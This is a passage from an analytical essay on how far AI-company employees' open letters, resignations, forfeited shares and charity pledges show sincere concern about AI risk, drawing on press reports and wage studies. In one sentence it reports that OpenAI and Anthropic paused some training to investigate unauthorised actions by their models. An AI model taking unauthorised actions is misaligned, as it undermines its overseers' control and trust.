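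The people who answered may not have been typical of the thousands who signed. They also gave their reasons after the letter had become famous, when some might have wanted to distance themselves from its more alarming passages. But their answers are direct evidence that people sign the same letter for very different reasons, and that a signatory can be sincere without holding the belief the public attributes to her.

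Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model, Grok, that November. Critics saw this as proof that he had signed only to slow his competitors. He hadn't strictly broken the letter's terms, because the pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's own tests placed Grok below GPT-4. Even so, the pause would have held back OpenAI while he caught up. His signature is poor evidence that he feared AI, because he would have had the same commercial reason to sign if he didn't.

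### What the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did next

At least three named signatories had resigned by the end of October. Coxon left Anthropic in September. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, left soon afterwards and criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Liguori left Google DeepMind in October.

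These three names come from comparing press reports with the July copy, which lists 867 people by name, so about one named signatory in 290 is known to have resigned. The real number is almost certainly higher, because journalists rarely report an ordinary engineer's quiet departure and outsiders can't match anonymous signatories to resignations. The July copy also omits people who signed later.

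Even a complete count would be difficult to interpret. The signatories hadn't promised to resign, and three months is a short time to judge them by. People also leave for reasons that have little to do with what they signed. Liguori objected mainly to military work, and she said that attention to "rogue" AI models distracted people from company leaders' decisions. Coxon did leave over the danger described in the letter, but he told an interviewer that he had reached his decision gradually and mostly emotionally, and The Irish Times reported that the Hugging Face hack had increased his concern. Neither explanation suggests that signing the letter led him to leave.

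A better test would compare signatories with their colleagues. By Trask's figures, about 25,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't signed on the first evening. If they had resigned in protest at the same rate as the named signatories, about 87 would have done so by the end of October. If the actual number was much smaller, that would suggest that signing helps to predict who will resign in protest, even if hardly any signatories do.

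Other signatories spoke up while keeping their jobs. Besides Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic, they include Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said in September that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Both statements go well beyond the July letter, and neither employer had asked for them. The letter may have made it easier to speak by showing people how many colleagues were concerned, but Coxon's resignation, only days earlier, was probably the more immediate cause.

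Much of what signatories do stays private. Six people told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, so several signatures from the same person may be little better evidence of commitment than one.

Senior signatories have more power to act, so it is fairer to judge them by their companies' conduct. Pachocki asked Aleksander Madry, who had led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks and left in May, to return and help with questions about the pace of AI progress. Madry agreed, and Infobae reported that the two would consider how the answers should affect the company's strategy. This is a modest step towards what the letter called for. But on 28 August, a month after Pachocki signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly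 more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models.

Anthropic's record since July is mixed too. In the autumn it agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, nearly the same access to its systems as its own employees. Such outside inspectors would help any government check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. But Anthropic also circulated the draft federal bill that Mowshowitz judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

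Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes how the draft would let the government halt a model's training. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally and persuade one federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. The draft would also bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents.

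Wiblin is not neutral, since he wants the public to put more pressure on AI companies, and he acknowledges that the White House would keep other tools, such as export controls. But the procedure he describes fits poorly with what Amodei signed. Pacing means being able to slow development gradually before an emergency, while the draft would let the government act only once it could prove that an emergency was close. The July signatories asked for an international effort, and the draft might be one part of Anthropic's plan for it. Still, the draft is better evidence about follow-through than any pay Amodei could give up.

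### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). All three had signed the July letter. OpenAI had endorsed that letter and hundreds of its employees had signed it, so the three are very unlikely to have lost their jobs for signing, and the dispute is about what they did afterwards.

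*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried, describes the investigation. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

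The researchers dispute the accusation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

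OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on monitoring and would keep working with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

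Alexander offers another explanation. He thinks the accusations now appear false, and that OpenAI was probably angry about a leak and dismissed some people close to the leak as a warning to others. He said this in passing, in an essay that encouraged AI employees to organise, and didn't set out his evidence.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. Someone might use disappearing messages to leak secrets, or out of ordinary caution about private conversations. If the researchers are right that there was no written explanation, the company's case is harder to check, but not necessarily false. OpenAI may also have had a valid reason to dismiss one of the three but not the others.

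Employees still at OpenAI, however, must weigh dissent against what they think might happen to them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the three researchers' warning that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who have never leaked anything may no longer know which conversations with outsiders the company will tolerate.

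In the earlier example, signing a letter carried a career risk worth $10,000, which could mean a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the dismissals led employees to think the chance was 5%, the risk would be worth $50,000. Like the dislike of lying in that example, the higher risk would stop some unworried people such as Carl from signing, which would make a signature better evidence of belief. But it would also stop some worried employees who couldn't afford to lose their jobs, so the public would hear less from the people it most needs to hear from. The change wouldn't make the July signatures better evidence, since people had signed before they knew about it.

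Google's response to protests also indicates what employers punish. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at two offices against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google dismissed about 28 people that week. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid puts the eventual total at about 50, and HR NEWS reports that both figures still circulate. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings, but some of the workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, and no outcome has become public.

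American law may not protect employees who dissent over what their company builds. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that the law can protect workers' political advocacy if it relates to their interests as employees. A letter about staffing on a safety team might qualify for protection more easily than one about human extinction or a foreign war.

The known dismissals followed sit-ins and alleged leaks, while thousands of people have signed letters without any reported punishment. Signing may still carry a risk later. Alexander warns that companies can easily identify a whistleblower who has already complained internally. When somebody leaks a document about safety, an employer might likewise suspect employees who signed publicly among the first.

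### The letters compared

The table lists only penalties that became public. "Follow-through" covers what people did after signing, whether or not the letter caused it.

| Letter | Signatories | Names | Employer's position | Demand | Known penalty for signing | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000, just under 5% of staff | Visible inside Google | Defended the contract, then let it lapse | Leave Maven and never build warfare technology | None | About a dozen resigned |
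| OpenAI staff, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Partly public | The board opposed it, while Altman and Microsoft stood to gain | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | None | Altman returned, so nobody had to carry out the threat |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | 13, a tiny share | 7 public, 6 anonymous | OpenAI defended its safety record | Freedom to criticise companies over risk | None | Senate testimony and a court brief; two signatories apparently joined Anthropic |
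| SB 1047, 2024 | More than 100, a small share | Many public | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it | Sign the bill | None | The governor vetoed the bill |
| Pentagon letter, 2026 | Hundreds | Some public | Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon | Refuse mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | None | Google announced a classified contract; no large refusal to work |
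| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,324 by August; 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and at most 1.9% at Google on the first day | About three quarters public | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Meta declined to comment | Government support for tools to pace AI development | None; OpenAI later dismissed three signatories for other stated reasons | At least three resigned and several spoke out; executives' record is mixed |

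## Resignations and forgone pay: what was given up

When AI employees resign in protest, outsiders usually don't know how many shares they lost, and sometimes can't be sure they lost any. Newspapers still often describe them as having given up a fortune.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. Resigning ended his salary and the vesting of his shares. He then had to decide whether to sign the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees, a decision with more money at stake.

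Under those papers, a former employee who wanted to keep her vested equity had 60 days to sign a release. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and she couldn't tell anyone that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them with shares they could not sell.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000.

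Kokotajlo's refusal is better evidence of belief than his resignation. People who resign can gain free time or a more interesting job. By refusing, Kokotajlo gained only the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is worth little to someone with no criticism to make. A bored employee with no fear of AI might well resign, but he would hardly risk most of his family's money for the right to say things he doesn't believe. Such an employee might still refuse out of anger at being threatened, so the refusal is not quite proof.

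Outsiders don't know how likely Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was to carry out its threat. If he put the chance at 50%, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000. Even at 10%, the expected loss would have been $170,000, or 8.5% of what his family owned.

In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. According to Astral Codex Ten, Sam Altman replied that he had not known about them. Piper then published company documents, one of them signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity. He may have signed it without reading the clause. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement agreements.

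Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost none of the $1.7 million, but he had refused before he knew that the company would back down.

Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, did sign its papers, and later said he had done so only to keep his vested equity. After OpenAI released him from them, he signed *A Right to Warn*. An outsider who had taken his earlier silence for a lack of concern would have been wrong. Such mistakes were likely because people who signed the papers couldn't explain why they were quiet.

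Kokotajlo has gained a good deal since he resigned. He founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, and became well known through *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might escape human control. When he resigned, he could probably have expected to find work at a non-profit. He is less likely to have foreseen the fame, most of which came a year later from the scenario.

### What Coxon lost at Anthropic

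Jacob Coxon had less to lose on paper, because none of his Anthropic shares had vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a claim about his motives, and it would be true however much he had forfeited. Critics who see warnings about AI as advertising can't explain his warnings by pointing to Anthropic shares.

How strongly Coxon's loss shows belief depends on its size, which he has not published. Suppose his grant vested over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. If the whole grant was worth $4 million, he gave up $500,000 in shares that he could have had by waiting two more months. If it was worth $400,000, he gave up $50,000, which a well-paid researcher might forgo just to leave a job he disliked.

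Coxon knew that the shares might soon be much easier to sell, because Anthropic had filed in June for a stock market listing. He would have reached six months at the company in about the second week of November, shortly before the listing. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP interview, reported that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and that the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to the French version of the interview, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

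The wealth of Anthropic's employees is a poor measure of what Coxon gave up. Many of them had joined years earlier, when the shares were far cheaper, and he would have owned only a first instalment of his shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Coxon could not have known in September what the shares would be worth.

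Coxon's post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views by the following day, Axios reported. In October, KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) reported that after Coxon's warning, Dario Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders had said AI development needed to slow down, though the timing doesn't show that he persuaded them.

An unconvinced employee might want that kind of attention, so it matters whether Coxon expected it. He expected some, since he had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert also suspected that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to spread the word. But AI researchers had resigned over safety before without much notice, and Lambert concluded that nobody, including Coxon, knew how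 widely news of this resignation would spread. Someone deciding in early September would have weighed the certain loss of the shares against a few days of news coverage.

Lambert's judgment of Coxon's sincerity is useful evidence because the two disagree. Lambert considers the probability of human extinction too low to be worth discussing, and he thinks that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, lose touch with how others see the technology. He still judged that Coxon was acting in good faith, partly because established researchers who knew about Coxon's plans had vouched for him.

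The attention was unpleasant too. Lambert said people from several camps attacked Coxon personally. AFP's reporter thought Coxon looked drawn in November and noticed him sometimes staring into space, although Coxon said he was fine.

### The OpenAI shares

Before joining Anthropic, Coxon worked at OpenAI on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He kept his OpenAI shares when he left. He hasn't said how many he has, but AFP reported that a November funding round valued the company at $1.25 trillion and that it planned to list in 2027.

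Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page lists a public conversation on 9 November between Coxon and Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford. Reich asked Coxon whether owning part of OpenAI undermined his credibility. According to NDTV, which published the fullest account of the exchange, Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would put him on higher moral ground, but said, "I like money, bro." He added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking. Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon agreed.

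Coxon's answer, which got him laughed at on social media, makes his earlier sacrifice slightly more impressive. A person who doesn't care about money gives up very little by leaving before his shares vest. Coxon says he does care, and he left anyway. But his OpenAI shares may already have made him rich enough not to need the Anthropic ones. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many shares he has.

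Reich's question also assumed that owning the shares made Coxon less believable. It may do so for people who think that talk of dangerous AI pushes up valuations, since the shares would then give him a reason to exaggerate. But Coxon has accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and wants politicians to slow it down. If he succeeds, his shares will probably lose value, so he is arguing against his own financial interest, like the chief scientist with $100 million in shares in the earlier example. Selling the shares would end the suspicion but also remove this evidence in his favour.

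Jacob Coxon's excuse for keeping his shares was weak. A donation can pay for researchers or lobbyists even if it does nothing for the donor's reputation, and he thinks only political action will slow the companies. He seems to have accepted this, or given in to the ridicule. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November included the item "Jacob Coxon pledges to donate his equity". On the same day, Coxon told AFP outside Anthropic's headquarters that he had committed to giving all the proceeds of his shares to AI safety organisations.

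He named no recipients and gave no date. He also didn't mention a contract, so the promise appears to be a revocable pledge. If he had named a charity, it might at least have been able to argue that it had made plans based on his promise.

Coxon might not have been able to hand over the shares that week, because OpenAI is still private and controls what its shareholders do with their stock. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported that the company had not allowed such gifts for years, to the growing frustration of current and former staff, before it opened a donation round to people with eligible shares. Coxon may have to wait for another round or for the listing. In the meantime, he could sign a binding agreement to give the shares to a particular charity.

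The pledge doesn't yet add much to the evidence of his sincerity. He made it after several days of mockery, when a promise would bring immediate relief and he wouldn't have to give anything up until 2027 or later. Someone who feared AI much less would have felt the same temptation. If he keeps the pledge, the gift will be much stronger evidence, particularly if it is most of what he owns. But outsiders will need to know how many shares he started with, because otherwise he could give away half of them and claim to have given them all.

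Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research. He said he might go back one day. His doubts are about whether resigning was useful, and don't suggest that he has become less afraid of AI.

### A sacrifice that earned no trust

The most expensive refusal of shares at an AI company was Altman's. He turned down a stake in OpenAI when it was setting up its ownership structure. His co-founder Greg Brockman took one, and it was worth nearly $30 billion earlier this year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* (2026). Altman now regrets the decision and told Vanity Fair that it had been a "big trust-destroying thing".

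Sam Altman's decision to forgo shares in OpenAI has not made him the most trusted executive in the industry. He was already rich from other investments, including stakes in Reddit and Stripe, so he could do without the shares more easily than most founders. He also never tied the sacrifice to a particular belief, as a researcher does when she resigns with a warning. People who couldn't see why he would run OpenAI for a salary of about $76,000 were free to imagine hidden reasons. And when he chose not to take shares, nobody could have expected such a stake to be worth $30 billion.

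### Losses that nobody has disclosed

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, posted a letter saying the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay objecting to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

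Both had been at their companies for about two years, long enough for some of their shares to have vested under an ordinary schedule. They probably lost their unvested shares, but neither appears to have said how many. Sharma planned to study poetry, so he probably did not leave for a better-paid job.

The resignations are evidence of different beliefs. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people confide to a chatbot. Her resignation should not be counted as a warning about extinction, just as not every signature on the 2023 pause letter should be.

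Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind, mainly over military work, after concluding that petitions were not enough. She first organised her colleagues, then withheld her own work, and finally resigned. Each step was a greater sacrifice than the last, and someone unconvinced could have stopped along the way. Her financial loss is unknown too, though she could sell any vested Google shares because they are publicly traded.

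The financial losses of David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh aren't public. Zarkesh didn't explain his exit from the industry until months later. He may have needed time to find the words or to get free of a contract, but the delay also gave him time to improve the story. A message he sent to a friend in the week he left would therefore be better evidence of his reasons than an essay he wrote later.

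| Person | Gave up or put at risk | Kept | Gained afterwards | Was the loss known at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | About $1.7 million in vested equity at risk; unvested equity lost | The vested equity, after OpenAI's reversal | Freedom to criticise; later a non-profit and fame | He knew the amount, but not whether OpenAI would take it |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Salary; probably unvested shares; amount unknown | Probably vested shares | Wide attention; planned to study poetry | Not public |
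| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Salary; probably unvested shares; amount unknown | Probably vested shares | A prominent newspaper essay | Not public |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | His whole Anthropic grant; amount unknown | OpenAI shares, whose proceeds he has pledged | More than 115 million views; no new job by 19 November | He knew the number of shares, but not their price after the listing |
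| Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Salary; any unvested shares; amount unknown | Unknown | A magazine article | Not public |
| Liguori, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Salary; any unvested shares; amount unknown | Any vested Google shares | Press coverage | Not public |
| Zarkesh | Unknown | Unknown | Some attention, months later | Not public |

Only Kokotajlo's row contains a dollar figure, and only he has said what share of his wealth was at stake. Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers who had resigned after years of work, "presumably after their stock vested". Even a researcher with years of vested stock usually loses something by leaving, because companies tend to keep granting new shares to people they want to retain.

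### What people give up for work they value

To judge how strongly a forfeited salary signals commitment, it helps to know how much pay people who don't fear catastrophe give up for work they prefer. Three studies give some idea of the amount.

In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked a small group of Cornell students to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs with the same duties and pay. One pair was writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes or for the American Cancer Society. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity. Frank then asked how much more the cigarette job would have to pay for them to switch. The average answer was about $24,000 a year and the median was $15,000, in 1990s dollars. For other pairs, such as working as an accountant at a petrochemical company or an art museum, the median was as low as $5,000.

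These students weren't giving up real money, and it is easy to turn down a hypothetical job on principle. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral work and had received more than one job offer, and compared the real offers each person had received. Jobs that allowed scientists to pursue and publish their own research paid roughly 25% less than jobs that didn't.

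Stern found a trade-off between freedom and money only when he compared the offers each scientist received. The trade-off disappeared when he compared offers across different people, since the most able scientists tended to get both. Estimating a sacrifice from average salaries has the same problem. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a charity may have been earning much more than OpenAI's average, or may have had an offer from a rival for twice as much. An estimate of what she gave up should therefore use the best offer she turned down.

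In experiments for *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people for small, real jobs through two online marketplaces and told some of them, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility. Those who were told asked for less pay for the same task, as much as 44% less in one experiment. Random assignment rules out the explanation that they were different to begin with. But the jobs were short and for employers the workers didn't know, and nobody had to give up a career to take one.

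The three studies are useful here because none of them involved people who thought their work might kill anyone. They suggest that many people with ordinary preferences would take a 25% pay cut for work they find more worthwhile. Carl's price in the earlier example therefore isn't close to zero. If he would like working at a charity, he might accept $75,000 less than a $300,000 salary without being at all worried about AI, so a pay cut of that size is weak evidence of fear. Losing 85% of a family's wealth is a far larger sacrifice than any these studies measured.

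The pay gap between AI companies and public-interest work has also become much wider than the gaps in these studies. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Ordinary US federal pay scales stopped at $195,200 in 2025, about an eighth of that amount. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000.

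A few very large pay packages raise that average, and the accounting value of private shares isn't cash. A junior engineer who moves to government gives up much less than $1.3 million a year. Still, many such moves would cut a researcher's pay by well over half, and a mild preference for worthy work probably wouldn't explain accepting that.

### Departures nobody hears about

The people in the table are known because they publicly explained why they left. An engineer who leaves because she is frightened, but tells her manager she wants more time with her children, would not appear on any list. The known resignations are therefore a minimum count, and they are probably not typical of the rest.

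Suppose 60 people leave a company in a year because they think its work is dangerous. Twenty are rich from vested holdings. The other 40 have very little, and some of them may give up a larger share of what they have than the rich do. Five of the 20 speak out, because they can afford lawyers and a long time without work, but only one of the 40 does. A journalist who interviewed all six might wrongly conclude that only rich people can afford to resign over AI, when two thirds of the people who resigned were not rich.

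Contracts partly determine which former employees speak publicly. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and criticised it in public had either refused to sign the release or was risking the equity they had signed it to protect. The public therefore heard mainly from people willing to take a large risk, so it overestimated how brave the average worried leaver was and underestimated how many worried leavers there were. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-compete terms of up to a year, on full pay. Researchers under those terms have a reason to leave quietly.

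The opposite error is also possible. Someone who left because he was tired or had quarrelled with his manager may later say he left over AI safety because that is a more dignified explanation. After Coxon's resignation, it would also have been a more rewarding one. Counting everyone who gives safety as a reason would then include some people who would have left anyway.

Companies know more about resignations than the public because they can see who has left and sometimes ask why. Coxon claimed at Stanford that the leading companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He offered no proof, according to NDTV's account of the event, and he has an interest in believing that resignations matter. But if he is even partly right, employees who might leave can influence a company without appearing in the news.

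Some of the largest sacrifices may not involve a resignation. A researcher at a government institute who turns down an offer from Anthropic gives up shares and several years of high pay. She has no exit to announce, and telling people about the offer would sound like boasting.

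## Public pledges: how often people and firms keep them

People who make public pledges announce a sacrifice before making it, unlike a researcher who gives up money by privately turning down an offer from Anthropic. Some pledges are much harder to back out of than others. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 drew attention to several kinds.

### What Anthropic's staff and founders have given

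Some Anthropic employees have already donated shares, which is a firmer commitment than a promise to give. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* cites a footnote about the donations in the company's IPO prospectus. Employees donated vested shares to charity in August, and in October Anthropic added about 28 million shares of its own, which its board valued at $2 billion.

Anthropic adds one share for every share donated by an employee whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, and three for every share donated by longer-serving staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarised reporting by TechCrunch. The employees' own gifts must therefore have come to between 9 million and 28 million shares, or roughly $700 million to $2 billion. They can't take these shares back. But donors often give to a donor-advised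 fund, an account at a charity from which they can recommend grants whenever they like, so a working charity may not receive any of the money for years.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme to match employees' share pledges, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and they have yet to hand over most of what they promised. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that the pledges might be worth $23 billion and the match $53 billion, if employees keep their pledges. At least one employee has described a pledge of half their shares as legally binding, but outsiders don't know how many colleagues have agreed to the same terms.

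Pledging shares under this programme is weak evidence that an employee fears AI. Suppose Carl joined Anthropic in 2022, owns $1 million in shares and loves animals. By pledging $500,000 he can send $2 million to animal charities, which could appeal to him whatever he thinks about AI. Pledging also gives him some influence over the company. Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees hold a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Perhaps 2,650 employees have joined the programme, while 546 had signed the July letter by its first evening. The generous match probably explains much of the difference.

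Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Dario Amodei first made the promise in a January essay about the risks of AI, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, citing Fortune. The prospectus repeats the promise but describes it as voluntary and revocable, and gives no dates or recipients.

The 80% that the founders pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. If they all keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion in total, or $4 billion each on average. They will also still run the company, because together they direct 50.1% of the votes, and each founder keeps a say in how those votes are used as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. Giving away 80% of their wealth is a large financial sacrifice, but it wouldn't change how any of them lives or works.

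A founder could make a pledge binding by signing a contract with a charity or putting shares into a donor-advised fund. The founders may have good reasons to wait, such as not yet knowing which causes they want to support. But some have had cash since at least April, when Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were among those who sold shares to investors, according to Protos.

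Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported that none of the founders' promised money had gone out by 29 November, ten days after the listing. KSL reported that the US Treasury Secretary said at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. Ten days is too short to judge whether anyone will keep a pledge. Most employees still can't sell their shares, so *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff* advised charities not to expect much money before the second quarter of 2027. If the founders have still given little by the end of 2027, the delay will begin to suggest that they won't keep their pledges.

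The clearest case of someone giving up Anthropic shares altogether is that of an outside investor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to their spokesperson. Because they are billionaires, the gift isn't strong evidence of how much they care. But they also fund AI safety research, and critics can no longer say that they hope to get richer from the company it studies.

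### How Anthropic arrives at a fifth

Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*, that figure combines the founders' and employees' pledges with a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The table is a rough reconstruction that uses Protos' total of 16.9 billion shares and converts TechCrunch's dollar estimate of staff pledges to shares at $95 each.

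| Part | Shares, in millions | Percentage of the company | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,350 | 8.0% | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 | 5.0% | Anthropic, which owns the fund |
| Shares reserved to match staff pledges | 550 | 3.3% | Depends on staff making their gifts |
| Staff pledges | 240 | 1.4% | Depends on the terms each employee signed |
| Total | 2,990 | 17.7% | |

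Rounding and earlier gifts might account for the gap between 17.7% and a fifth. Nearly half of the total depends on seven people who can change their minds. TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion leaves out the founders, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of a fifth.

The 5% in the fund is a different kind of promise, since Anthropic has committed the shares but still controls them. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the company will make the decisions and can choose how much to disclose. A private foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and publish its tax returns. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and won't use any of the equity for lobbying. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI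 backlash* (2026) noted that the board has discretion over whether to add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half.

It is also unclear who pays for the fund. Before the listing, Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reported that nobody knew whether the company would issue new shares for the fund. If the company did, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by about 5%, and the founders, who own a tenth of the company, would bear about a tenth of the cost.

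Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but told Boston 25 News that he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening (*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). The head of Coefficient Giving, the funder that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) stressed that he was describing a model's projection, which depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. A charity that hires staff based on such a projection is relying on people who haven't promised it any money.

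### Do people keep giving?

The founders' record will take years to build up, but other people, including some at Anthropic, have been making revocable pledges for longer. In 2010, while still a student, Dario Amodei pledged through Giving What We Can to give away 10% of his income for the rest of his working life. The organisation began in Oxford in 2009 with 23 members and now has about 11,500. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have made the same pledge, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported in Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). They include the founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Takvim also names Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. Coxon has since pledged all the proceeds of his OpenAI shares.

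Amodei made his Giving What We Can pledge more than a decade before he became rich, so he can't have made it to protect a company's reputation. He also once explained publicly how he had directed a $10,000 gift to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. This is decent evidence that he cared about giving when he had little to give. It isn't evidence that he feared AI, because the pledge was about poverty until Giving What We Can widened it in 2014. Members can now count donations to AI safety.

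Giving What We Can asks members to record what they donate, but it can't make them donate or report. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, it found that members were less likely to record any donations the longer ago they had pledged. Those who still recorded donations gave more, which made up for those who had stopped, so the average per member did not fall over time. The evaluation also found that fewer than 1% of donors accounted for half of the money. The average is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a typical member kept the pledge, because a few large donations can offset many lapsed members.

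When members stop reporting their gifts, it is hard to tell how many have kept the pledge. Suppose 100 people pledged ten years ago and 50 of them still record gifts of 10% of their income. The share who kept the pledge could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, since some of the others may be giving without recording it. If researchers picked 20 of the silent members at random, persuaded all of them to show their tax returns and found that eight still gave 10%, the best estimate would be 70%. In practice some of the 20 would refuse, and they would probably be the ones who had stopped giving that much.

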